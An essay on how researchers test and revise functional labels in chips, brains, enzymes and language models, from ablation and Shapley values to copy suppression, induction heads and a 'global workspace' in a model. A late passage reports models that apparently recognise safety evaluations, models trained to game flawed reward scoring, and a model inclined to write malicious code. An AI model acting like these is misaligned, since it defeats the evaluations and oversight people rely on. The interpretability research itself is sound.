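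The most successful method was related to the one that Norman-Haignere and colleagues used on the 165 sounds. It approximated the activity of all 3,510 transistors as a mixture of six patterns. Jonas and Kording compared these patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some of the patterns followed the two phases of the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These labels are correct, but the researchers could assign them only because they already had a list of named signals. They had also chosen six patterns because that number made the results easiest to interpret. Since the clock times everything the processor does, finding it explains very little about how the processor adds two numbers.

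In earlier work, Jonas and Kording had also obtained some useful results by grouping the transistors in part of the chip by their connections. One group contained the transistors that store information, and another contained those that control access to the registers. The methods therefore found real parts of the design but didn't show how these parts work together.

### How much a chip resembles a brain

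Jonas and Kording acknowledge many differences between the chip and a brain. Neurons are noisy and slow, work in parallel, and have far more inputs than a transistor. Brains also evolved, whereas a small team designed the chip. But several of the differences should have made the chip easier to understand. It has only one kind of transistor, it behaves the same way every time, and the researchers could record and alter all of it.

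The processor also differs from a brain or a trained network in that it runs whatever program it reads, while they store much of what they have learned in their own connections. A brain could therefore have a part for faces, but a processor can't have a part for Donkey Kong. The Donkey Kong experiment shows that removing parts can produce evidence for such labels even in a system where they can't be right, but it doesn't show that they are always wrong.

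The neuroscientist Tyler Benster also points out, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, that a damaged chip usually either runs a program or crashes, while damage to a brain tends to change behaviour more subtly. He describes a study in which Nikita Vladimirov and colleagues recorded nearly all the neurons of young zebrafish and then destroyed small groups of them with a laser. In one case, the fish swam more often after losing an area that researchers had thought was important for swimming.

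Benster agrees that removing transistors one by one would not explain the chip, but he thinks stimulation could. Researchers could vary the inputs of a single transistor and record its output, then do the same for small groups until they recognised logic gates, and then for larger circuits such as adders. Together with the wiring diagram, this might give them the engineer's hierarchy of transistors, gates and larger circuits.

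This would probably work for a chip. A gate with two inputs has only four input states, and even a circuit that adds two eight-digit binary numbers has 65,536, which a computer can test quickly. A neuron may have thousands of inputs that each vary continuously, so no one could test every combination. Benster also notes that researchers would have to know where the brain's modules are, and that nobody knows whether the brain has such a hierarchy.

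*A dynamical perspective* compares single-cell studies of gene regulation to the chip experiment, because these studies have produced a lot of data but often haven't explained the mechanism satisfactorily. It recommends following cells over time and combining large-scale measurements with large-scale interventions.

### Why one removal at a time can fail

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, responded to the chip experiment by testing the removal of parts on a network small enough to examine completely. They used an evolutionary algorithm to produce a 19-neuron network that plays Space Invaders. It scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random moves and 1,652 for a person.

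When the researchers removed one neuron at a time, removing either of two input neurons did the most damage. Removing neuron 0, along with all 11 of its connections, made little difference. Yet cutting only the connection from neuron 0 to itself ruined the network's play and did more damage than cutting any other single connection.

Neuron 0 turned out to be the output for doing nothing. An input neuron, number −4, excites it, and its connection to itself keeps its activity down. Without this self-connection, neuron 0 becomes too active and the player freezes. If the connection from neuron −4 is also missing, nothing drives neuron 0 and the network plays normally again. Here is a simplified version, in which a network that plays scores 1 and one that freezes scores 0:

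| Connections removed | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Self-connection | 0 |
| Connection from neuron −4 | 1 |
| Both | 1 |

The interaction score for the two thermometers would be 0 − 1 − 0 = −1 here, the same as when both thermometers are necessary. Researchers therefore can't use this score to tell the two cases apart unless they also look at the separate losses.

Fakhar and Hilgetag therefore used the Shapley value, which economists devised to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members. A part's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that part is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the parts. In the simplified version, adding the self-connection first changes nothing, because the score is 1 with or without it. Adding it second raises the score from 0 to 1, so its Shapley value is 0.5. The connection from neuron −4 lowers the score by 1 if it is added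 first and changes nothing if it is added second. Its value is therefore −0.5, which reflects a harmful effect that removing it alone would not have revealed.

Fakhar and Hilgetag estimated these values for the real network from 1,000 random orders. Neuron 0 now came first, and neuron −4 had a negative value. But someone who knew only the ranking might call neuron 0 the "playing neuron", when its activity means "do nothing" and it helps mainly by inhibiting itself. Fakhar and Hilgetag had to examine the neurons' activity to learn this, and they stress that the values measure how much a part contributes, not what it computes.

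Removing transistors in combination would have the same limitation. It might reveal backup circuits in the chip, but it couldn't show whether the transistors were specific to Donkey Kong or performed subtraction unless the researchers also changed the programs.

### Twenty-four components with hidden roles

In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, Tomaszewski (2026) built a circuit with 24 components to test whether interventions can recover known roles. He named the components randomly so that their names gave no clue to their roles.

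| Role | Components | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 3 | Large loss |
| Redundant | 3 pairs | Large loss only if both are missing |
| Complementary | 3 pairs | Losing one stops the contribution of both |
| Replaceable | 2, each with a standby copy | A loss that the copy can repair |
| Peripheral | 3 | Small loss |
| Neutral | 2 | No loss |

Tomaszewski removed each component on its own, removed 56 of the 276 possible pairs, and tried eight substitutions, in which one component took another's place. A learning algorithm then used the results to predict the effects of interventions he had not yet carried out. He repeated the test on 20 versions of the circuit.

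The learning algorithm ranked the critical components perfectly, but so did simpler methods, including one that used only the size of the weights. Pairs were a harder test, which Tomaszewski scored by average precision, a measure that equals 1 if all the true pairs are ranked first. Only 3 of the 276 pairs are redundant, so a random ranking would score about 0.011. He got the same score by assuming that the loss from removing two components is the sum of the separate losses, while the algorithm scored 0.54. The algorithm also did well on replaceable components (0.75, compared with 0.06 for the simpler method), but scored only 0.016 for complementary pairs.

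Tomaszewski had checked that removing both members of a complementary pair would show their interaction, so the interventions could have identified these pairs. The algorithm failed because it had seen only a fifth of the pairs and had to infer the rest. In a second experiment, increasing the number of tested pairs from 4 to 56 reduced the algorithm's average prediction error from 0.034 to 0.015.

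Average error can be misleading, though. In the first experiment, adding the separate losses gave an error of 0.004 on the untested pairs, much lower than the algorithm's 0.027, because most pairs don't interact. On test cases chosen because their components do interact, adding the losses gave an error of 0.054, compared with the algorithm's 0.028. A version of the algorithm that had learned only from single removals had an error of 0.021, so learning from pairs as well did not help with these cases.

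The circuit is an easy test in one respect, because every component has exactly one role. The roles also describe only how the circuit depends on each component, so a researcher who correctly identifies a component as "critical" still doesn't know what it does.

### Transformers with known circuits

Other researchers have built transformers whose workings they know. In 2023, David Lindner and colleagues introduced Tracr, which translates a short program into the weights of a transformer. The program might reverse a sequence or calculate what fraction of the letters so far are x. Researchers know which attention head or MLP carries out each step of the program.

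However, these weights look very different from those that training produces. Most are zero, and the program's variables are neatly separated in activation space. A method might find the circuit only because it is so tidy.

Rohan Gupta and colleagues tried to solve this problem in 2024 with InterpBench, a collection of transformers that they trained to follow chosen algorithms. They used the interchange intervention as a training target instead of a test, and also penalised any effect from swapping activity outside the intended circuit. The resulting weights look more like those of an ordinary model, but the researchers still know where the circuit is.

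Researchers used the InterpBench transformers, whose circuits are known, to compare methods that search for circuits automatically. One of the best known, ACDC, patches one connection at a time and deletes it if the output barely changes. Faster methods estimate the effects of all the connections at once from gradients, which measure how the output would respond to very small changes. ACDC was among the most accurate methods, but none of them recovered every circuit perfectly.

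In 2025, Aaron Mueller and colleagues included a transformer from InterpBench in a larger comparison, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Gradient-based methods and learned masks were best at finding circuits. In a separate test of locating where a model stores a particular variable, distributed alignment search did best, and sparse autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons. Most of the benchmark's models were ordinary language models with no known circuit, so the researchers had to judge a circuit by how well it reproduced the model's behaviour.

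### Many explanations that pass the same tests

Judging circuits by their behaviour works well only if few circuits can pass the test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues checked this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) by training networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise.

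The researchers tested two ways of explaining a network. The first is to find a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right answers by itself, and then label its neurons with logical operations such as "and" and "or". The second is to choose an algorithm and then use interchange interventions to look for neurons that could hold its variables.

Neither method gave a unique answer. Many different circuits computed XOR without error, and one circuit could have several consistent sets of labels. Two different algorithms for XOR also passed every interchange intervention, each at several places in the network.

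An even smaller invented network shows how one neuron can have two labels. Its first neuron adds the inputs, and its second subtracts 1 from their sum and replaces any negative result with zero. The network's output is the first neuron's activity minus twice the second's.

| Inputs | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

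Neuron 2 is active only when both inputs are 1, so its label is "and". Two descriptions of the network fit every row of the table, depending on what we count as "true" in neuron 1. If we count any activity, neuron 1's label is "or", and the network computes "or, but not and". If we count only an activity of exactly 1, neuron 1 already computes XOR and the output passes it on.

Swapping in a neuron's value from a different input can distinguish the two labels in this case. Suppose we give the network the inputs 1 and 1 but set neuron 1 to 1, its value for the inputs 0 and 1. If neuron 1 held the answer, the output should be 1. The output is 1 − 2 = −1, which is closer to 0, the output expected under the "or" label. Méloux and colleagues' result is more troubling because, in their networks, several explanations remained even after every possible swap.

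They accept that people often explain the same thing in several compatible ways, for instance at different levels of detail. To exclude such cases, they compared only explanations of the same behaviour at the same level. The explanations they found therefore conflict over which steps the network carries out or where in the network those steps happen.

Méloux and colleagues suggest three responses. Researchers could stop expecting a unique explanation and accept any that lets them predict or control the network. They could adopt stricter criteria so that fewer explanations qualify. Or they could require an explanation to satisfy several different kinds of test, as Martina Vilas and colleagues propose.

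When two circuits explain a behaviour equally well, the best response depends on what the label is for. An engineer who only wants to switch off the behaviour may not care which circuit she has found. But if she wants to know whether a model has worked out an answer before a certain layer, the labels "or" and "XOR" lead to opposite conclusions, and she needs a test that distinguishes them. It is unclear whether larger networks make the problem better or worse. They receive many more possible inputs, which could rule out more explanations, but they also contain many more possible circuits.

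### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

Researchers can also test interpretation methods on a transformer with random weights, because they know it hasn't learned anything from text. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on such models and on trained Pythia models, then had a language model label the features. In many cases, the labels predicted the features' activity about as well for the random models as for the trained ones.

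Labels for the features of a random network can still be correct. The network gives every word its own pattern of activity, so an autoencoder can find a feature that is active whenever the text contains "Paris". The label "the word Paris" would describe this feature accurately and get a high score. But the structure comes from the text and the autoencoder, so the label doesn't describe anything the network has learned.

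Defenders of sparse autoencoders can reply that features from trained and random models still differ in kind. In 2023, Anthropic researchers reported that many features from a small transformer with random weights responded to a single token. Features from trained models more often respond to a subject or a use of language that many different words can express. Heap and colleagues consider the usual scores useful but insufficient, and recommend also measuring how abstract the features are.

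This reply seems reasonable, but it means an average label score is the wrong thing to report. A researcher who finds a feature for legal language should check whether an untrained copy of the model has a similar one. Even if the untrained copy doesn't, she has shown only that training produced the feature, not that the model uses it.

### From built systems to trained ones

Failures on built systems are usually more informative about trained networks than successes are. Removing one part at a time gave the wrong picture of a network with only 19 neurons, and nothing about a larger network would prevent the same error. If a method gives good scores to random transformers, the same scores can't be strong evidence about trained ones.

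A method's failure on a built system is weaker evidence against the method if the system lacks a property the method relies on. Localisers and ablations work best when different tasks depend on different parts, but the chip runs every game on the same parts. Their failure to produce sensible game labels for the chip's parts is therefore a weak reason to doubt the label "fusiform face area", which has also passed other tests. It is a better reason to doubt any label based on only two or three tasks.

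A method that succeeds on a designed system may not work as well on a trained network, because designers usually give each part one role and put clear boundaries around the circuit. Trained networks have polysemantic neurons and backup heads, and their circuits may have no clear boundaries. Even if a method's error rates stayed the same, its results could be much less reliable in a large model. Suppose it finds 90% of the connections in a circuit and wrongly includes 5% of the others. In a network with 1,000 connections, 100 of which belong to the circuit, it will report 90 correct connections and 45 wrong ones. In a network with 100,000 connections and a circuit of the same size, it will report 90 correct connections and 4,995 wrong ones.

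## Labels that were later revised

Researchers usually discover that a part of a brain, cell or trained network has the wrong label only when somebody tests the part in a new way. This has happened to well-known labels in all three fields, and some are still disputed.

### Faces or expertise

Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues named the fusiform face area in 1997. They scanned 15 people, and in 12 of them a patch of the brain responded more to faces than to common objects. It also responded more to faces than to houses, hands or scrambled faces, which ruled out several simpler explanations.

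Isabel Gauthier and colleagues noticed that comparisons of responses to faces and houses had not accounted for practice. Most people have spent their lives telling individual faces apart, but hardly anyone has practised on houses. In 1999 Gauthier's team trained people to recognise individual Greebles, which are invented objects. The face area responded more to Greebles in the trained people than in people without the training. In 2000 the team reported that it also responded more to birds in bird experts and to cars in car experts. If the area serves any kind of visual expertise, the name "face area" is too narrow.

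Defenders of the name reply that the area's response to faces usually remains the largest, and that experts may pay more attention to the things they love. In 2014 Constantin Rezlescu and colleagues described two people who could no longer recognise faces after brain damage but learned to recognise Greebles as well as other people. This is hard to explain if both abilities depend on the same mechanism, although a few hours of practice with Greebles may not produce the same kind of expertise as a lifetime of seeing faces.

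The dispute over whether the "face area" handles faces or expertise in general partly confuses two meanings of "function", what an area does and why it exists. In 2017 Michael Arcaro and colleagues reported that monkeys raised without seeing faces did not develop the usual face-selective patches. This suggests that experience helps explain why such areas exist, but not that the area handles expertise in general in adults. "Face area" is still a good description of what the area mostly responds to, although the stimulation experiments did not settle the rest of the dispute.

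### The amygdala and fear

The amygdala is a group of cell clusters deep in each side of the brain. Joseph LeDoux and others helped make it famous as the brain's fear centre. They taught rats that a tone meant an electric shock, and found that rats with a damaged amygdala no longer froze at the tone. Evidence from people seemed to support this label. *Subregional Shape Alterations in the Amygdala in Patients with Panic Disorder* cites earlier work in which damage to both amygdalas left a patient unable to learn such responses or recognise fear. The best-known patient with such damage, S.M., was not afraid of snakes or haunted houses.

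These tests all used threats from outside the body. Researchers can also provoke panic from inside it by asking people to take one deep breath of gas containing 35% carbon dioxide. *Carbon Dioxide Inhalation* reports that healthy people usually feel intense anxiety but rarely have a full panic attack. There were good reasons to expect people without an amygdala to feel less. *Chronic immobilization stress occludes in vivo cortical activation in an animal model* mentions earlier proposals that the amygdala is vital to this kind of panic, and some amygdala neurons can detect carbon dioxide directly.

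In 2013 Justin Feinstein and colleagues gave the test to S.M. and to twin sisters with similar amygdala damage. All three panicked, compared with three of 12 people without brain damage. If the damage made no difference, there would be about a 4% chance that the six people who panicked included all three patients. This is weak evidence that an intact amygdala restrains panic, but even one patient's panic shows that a person can feel fear without an amygdala. *Defensive eye-blink startle responses in a human experimental model of anxiety* describes a proposed network for the response that also includes the hypothalamus and parts of the brainstem.

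Joseph LeDoux now rejects the label "fear centre" for the amygdala. He argues that his rat experiments revealed a circuit that detects threats and produces defensive responses such as freezing, and that the conscious feeling of fear depends largely on the cortex. He prefers the term "threat conditioning" to "fear conditioning" because nobody measured what the rats felt. Michael Fanselow and others disagree and use "fear" for the state that produces the defensive responses.

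The label "threat detector" may still be too narrow for the amygdala. In 2006 Joseph Paton and colleagues found neurons in the monkey amygdala that responded to pictures predicting a drink, and others that responded to pictures predicting an unpleasant puff of air. The amygdala may also be too large for a single label. *Estrogens, age, and, neonatal stress* divides it into three main structures and assigns them different functions. For example, the basolateral part contains neurons that detect carbon dioxide, while the medial part regulates innate emotional behaviour.

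### Enzyme names that spread by copying

Biologists classify enzymes, which are proteins that speed up chemical reactions, with four-part numbers such as 1.1.3.15. The first three parts specify the general type of reaction, and the last specifies which substances take part. Biologists have tested only a small share of known proteins in the laboratory. They usually label a new protein by searching a database for proteins with a similar sequence and copying the label of the best match.

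Copying a label from one protein to a similar one works well for close relatives, but a small change in a sequence can change what an enzyme acts on. Copied labels are also copied again. Suppose a biologist has tested protein A, B got its label from A, C from B, and D from C. If each step preserves the correct function 90% of the time, D's label has about a 73% chance of being right (0.9³). If someone later corrects B's label, C and D may keep the wrong one.

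Early estimates of how often labels are wrong came from comparing the labels that different groups gave the same genes. *ENZYMAP* describes a comparison of three groups' labels for one bacterium, which gave an error rate of 7% to 15%. Such figures are lower limits, because the groups may agree on a wrong label. Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009), in *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, instead checked four databases against 37 well-understood enzyme families. The labels in Swiss-Prot, which experts check by hand, were almost all correct. In the other three databases, average error rates ranged from 5% to 63% across the six larger groups that contain these families.

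According to *Key challenges for the creation and maintenance of specialist protein resources*, the labels were usually too specific, naming an exact function when the evidence supported only a general one. Software can introduce the same error. According to *ENZYMAP*, the KEGG database had only a partial enzyme number, such as 1.1.3 with the last part missing, for 135 *E. coli* genes. It had wrongly linked 58 of these genes to specific reactions of that general type.

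*Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation* (2021) tested the activity of 122 proteins representing enzyme class 1.1.3.15 in the laboratory. Many did not carry out the reaction given by their label, and the researchers confirmed four other activities among them. From sequence similarities and the proteins' recognisable sections, they inferred that at least 78% of the class may have the wrong label. This figure is for one little-studied class, so it doesn't contradict the lower rates that Schnoes and colleagues found elsewhere, but it suggests that their well-studied families may give too favourable a picture of other families.

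### From negative name movers to copy suppression

In one case from language models, the new label was clearly better than the old one. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They gave the label "name movers" to the heads that copy "Mary", and "negative name movers" to two other heads that also attended to "Mary" but made it less probable.

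The label was well supported for this kind of sentence. When the researchers replaced each head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution from a sentence containing three unrelated names, the model favoured the correct name more strongly. They also calculated what the heads would write if they attended only to a given name. In 98% of cases, that name was among the five that the head would suppress most, compared with 12% for an average head. The researchers could only guess why a model would have heads that suppress the correct answer, and suggested that these heads might help it avoid very confident mistakes.

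McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, examined one of the two heads, L10H7, on ordinary web text. They found that it suppresses words of every kind, in three steps:

1. Earlier parts of the model predict a word that has already appeared, such as "love" after "All's fair in love and".
2. The head attends to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the score of "love", which makes other words, such as "war", more probable.

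The weights supported this description. For about 85% of the tokens in the model's vocabulary, attending to a token makes the head suppress that token more than nearly any other. To measure how much of the head's behaviour the description covers, the researchers removed everything from its output except copy suppression. They compared the resulting change in the model's predictions, D_kept, with the change from removing the head's whole direct contribution, D_removed. The share explained was

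1 − D_kept / D_removed,

or 76.9%. The description doesn't predict exactly when or how strongly the head will act, but it explains why the head opposes "Mary". The name movers have predicted a name that is already in the text, and the head usually improves the model's predictions by lowering such words.

The new label also changes how to interpret an ablation. If researchers remove the name movers, L10H7 has less to suppress, so it lowers the score for "Mary" by less and the removal appears to do less damage. On this task, L10H7 and the other negative head accounted for 39% of the model's self-repair.

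*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes heads that attend to the repeated name ("John" in the example) and lower its score, in models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters. This suppression helps because "John" is the wrong answer. The label "negative" therefore depended on which name the head suppressed.

The old label is still used. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 called L10H7 a "Negative name mover (subject suppressor)". The words "subject suppressor" misstate the original claim, which was that the head lowers the model's score for "Mary", because the subject is "John".

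### Which heads learn from examples

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in a prompt, such as "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", without any change to its weights. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads are the main source of this ability. These heads appear early in training, just as models get much better at using earlier text, and removing them from small models made the models worse at it.

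Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, found similar evidence in a larger model, Llama-3-8B. In one task, the model had to learn from ten examples to tell whether a four-letter string repeated a pair, as X H X H does. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| What they disabled | 1% of heads | 3% of heads |
|---|---|---|
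| Nothing | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Induction heads | 59.7% | 51.5% |
| Only the attention pattern typical of induction | 65.3% | 58.7% |
| Random heads from the same layers | 85.9% | 79.7% |

A second kind of head, the function-vector head, complicates this result. Researchers average the output of each of these heads over many prompts for a task, such as giving antonyms, and add the averages together to get a function vector. Adding this vector to the model's activity can make the model give antonyms without any examples. To find these heads, researchers shuffle the answers in a prompt's examples so that the examples no longer reveal the task. They then replace one head's output with its average from unshuffled prompts and measure how much more probable the right answer becomes.

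Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of the models, the top 2% of heads for induction and the top 2% for function vectors did not overlap. But in most models, a typical function-vector head scored higher on induction than 90% to 95% of all heads, so earlier researchers who removed induction heads may also have removed heads that carry function vectors.

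Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this had about as little effect on accuracy on 19 language tasks as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still caused a large drop in accuracy. In the smallest model, removing either kind had about the same effect.

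The studies had also used "in-context learning" to refer to different measurements. Olsson and colleagues compared how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text with how well it predicts the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt measured accuracy on tasks with ten examples. In all but the smaller models, removing induction heads hurt the first measure more than removing function-vector heads did, and the reverse was true for the second. The claim that induction heads drive in-context learning could therefore hold for how models use a long text but not for how they learn a task from examples.

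This explanation doesn't fully account for Crosbie and Shutova's results. They measured a large model's accuracy with examples in the prompt, and blocking the induction pattern alone caused most of the drop in accuracy. Their letter task may depend much more on matching and copying than a task such as giving antonyms does. However, they did not separate induction heads from function-vector heads, so some of the heads they altered may have carried function vectors too.

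*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) later supported the revision, finding that function-vector heads matter for tasks that require more than copying. But the balance between these heads and induction heads depends on how a model is built. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) studied models that grow by duplicating layers during training and models that run some of their layers twice. Both relied more on induction heads for learning from examples than an ordinary model did, although function-vector heads remained important.

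The new label may also need dividing. Han-yu Wang's *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) tested candidate function-vector heads on tasks in which three models had to infer a rule for labelling pairs of numbers. Some heads supported the right answer and others opposed it; Wang calls these writers and cancellers. In one model, setting the cancellers' output to zero raised accuracy from 54.6% to 61.4%. Removing the writers lowered the right answer's advantage (its log-probability minus the wrong answer's) by 0.25, and removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29. Removing both barely changed it, so a researcher who removed only the whole group would have concluded that these heads do nothing.

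Caution is warranted because the model was barely better than guessing to begin with, and replacing the cancellers' output with its average, which disturbs a model less, didn't improve accuracy in every case. The group of heads that opposed the right answer on one rule task also supported it when the model had to give antonyms, so "canceller" describes what a head does in one task.

### A workspace borrowed from the brain

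In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic called part of a language model a "global workspace", a term from neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, many specialised processes in the brain work separately and unconsciously, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace where all of them can use it to speak, reason or plan.

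The researchers looked for directions in activation space that represent words the model is ready to say. For each layer, they estimated how a small change in the layer's state affects the model's final state at the same and later positions in a text, and averaged this over 1,000 texts. The average shows which words each direction tends to make more probable, now or later. Only a few of these directions are strongly active at any moment, and the researchers call the combinations of these few directions the J-space.

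In one experiment, researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then answered "French" when asked for the passage's language and "the franc" when asked for the country's old currency. But when it continued the passage, it still wrote in Spanish.

| Property of the brain's workspace | In the language model |
|---|---|
| The system can report the contents | Tested: replacing a concept changes the report |
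| It can hold something in mind on request | Tested: results of a calculation appear while the model writes an unrelated sentence |
| It reasons with the contents | Tested: they include intermediate steps |
| Many processes can use the same contents | Tested: one replacement changes answers to several questions |
| Most processing stays outside | Tested: the J-space covers less than 10% of the variance in a layer |
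| Limited capacity and wide connections | Tested: about 25 concepts at once, with unusually broad links to the weights |
| Separate specialised processors | Not claimed: no clear equivalent |
| Loops that broadcast and sustain the contents | Not claimed: information passes through the layers once per token |
| Sudden, all-or-none entry, called ignition | Uncertain: some signs of competition |

The researchers selected directions that make words more probable, so it is not very surprising that the model can report them. The evidence that the model also reasons with them supports the label much more strongly, because the selection didn't guarantee that result.

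Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the global workspace theory of the brain, wrote the commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) at Anthropic's invitation. They call the finding a landmark but list several differences between the J-space and the brain's workspace. Human working memory holds about three or four items, compared with 25 in the J-space, although later analyses suggested that the J-space's words express only about six separate ideas. Their theory predicts special neurons with long connections, whereas the J-space uses the same units as the rest of the model. They also wanted better evidence of ignition. In a later analysis, the early layers represented both readings of an ambiguous input, and the J-space soon settled on one.

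Researchers propose giving the model tests that neuroscientists use on people. In one test, a person learns that one signal predicts another after a delay, which is thought to require consciousness. In preliminary results from a version adapted for the model, removing the J-space made the model worse at predicting a word from an earlier one when other words came between them, but not when the two were adjacent.

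Dehaene and Naccache have an interest in their theory's success, so their doubts about ignition and recurrence are stronger evidence than their praise. For now, "workspace" seems to describe what these directions do reasonably well but how the model is built poorly. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether any of this involves subjective experience.

### What it costs to act on a label

Even an accurate label for where a model stores a fact can be a poor guide to which weights to edit. Causal tracing, a form of activation patching, is a common way to find that location. Researchers add noise to a name in the prompt, such as "Colosseum", to disrupt the answer, then look for a place where patching in the original activity restores the answer. The weights there seem the natural ones to edit to change what the model says.

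In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues tested the assumption that locating a fact in a language model shows where to edit it. They found that how well an edit worked at a given layer was essentially unrelated to the causal tracing results for that layer. Edits often succeeded in fairly early layers even when tracing had located the fact in other layers. The finding held for other ways of locating facts, other editing methods and other models.

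Tracing shows which activity carries a fact in a particular run of a network, whereas an edit succeeds wherever a change to the weights can override the answer. The best layer to edit may therefore differ from the one that tracing identifies. Similarly, an engineer may correctly find that part B of a heating controller holds the temperature reading, but she can make the heating come on sooner by changing B, the dial or the comparison between them. A developer who uses tracing to choose the layer does many extra runs without getting a better edit.

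Wrong labels matter more when a developer uses them to judge whether a model is safe. Gurnee and colleagues used the J-space in this way. In some safety evaluations, it contained words such as "fake" and "fictional" even though the model had not written that it suspected a test. The researchers took these words as a sign that the model recognised the evaluation, in which case it might not behave as well outside a test.

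Researchers checked the label "recognises a test" by removing the directions it described and running the evaluation again. In some cases the model then showed new harmful tendencies. This is better evidence for the label than the associated words alone, because it links the directions to behaviour. But removing a direction may also disrupt something else, so the result supports the label only if removing other, equally active directions has less effect.

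The researchers also tested models whose faults they already knew. They had trained one to get high scores from the flawed scoring systems used in training, and its J-space contained "reward" and "bias". In another, which tended to write malicious code, they found "secretly" and "trick". The labels were right in both cases, but a model trained to misbehave may represent its aims more clearly than one that acquired a fault by accident. The method also mainly covers concepts that fit into a single token, so a model could have such aims even if no suspicious words are found.

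### Kinds of error

| Error | Example | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few conditions | Testing the amygdala only with threats from outside the body | A different source of fear, such as carbon dioxide |
| Confounded conditions | Comparing faces, which everyone has practised on, with houses | Experts on birds or cars |
| Too narrow a name | "Negative name mover" for a head that suppresses all kinds of words | Ordinary, varied text |
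| Too broad a name | "Fear centre" for a circuit that produces defensive responses | Patients who feel fear without it |
| Wrong division into parts | Treating writers and cancellers as one group | Removing each subgroup separately |
| Borrowed name | "Global workspace" | A separate test of each property that the name implies |

One label can involve several of these errors. Olsson and colleagues' claim about induction heads, for instance, had a confound, and its term "in-context learning" covered two different abilities.

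The errors also need different remedies. If the conditions were too few or confounded, researchers can keep the same part and test it again under better conditions. If the division into parts was wrong, more tests of the same part will only give a more precise average of things that behave differently. A borrowed name is harder to correct because much of what it implies may be true, and readers tend to assume the rest. Copying can spread any of these errors to people who have never seen the original evidence, as it did in the enzyme databases.
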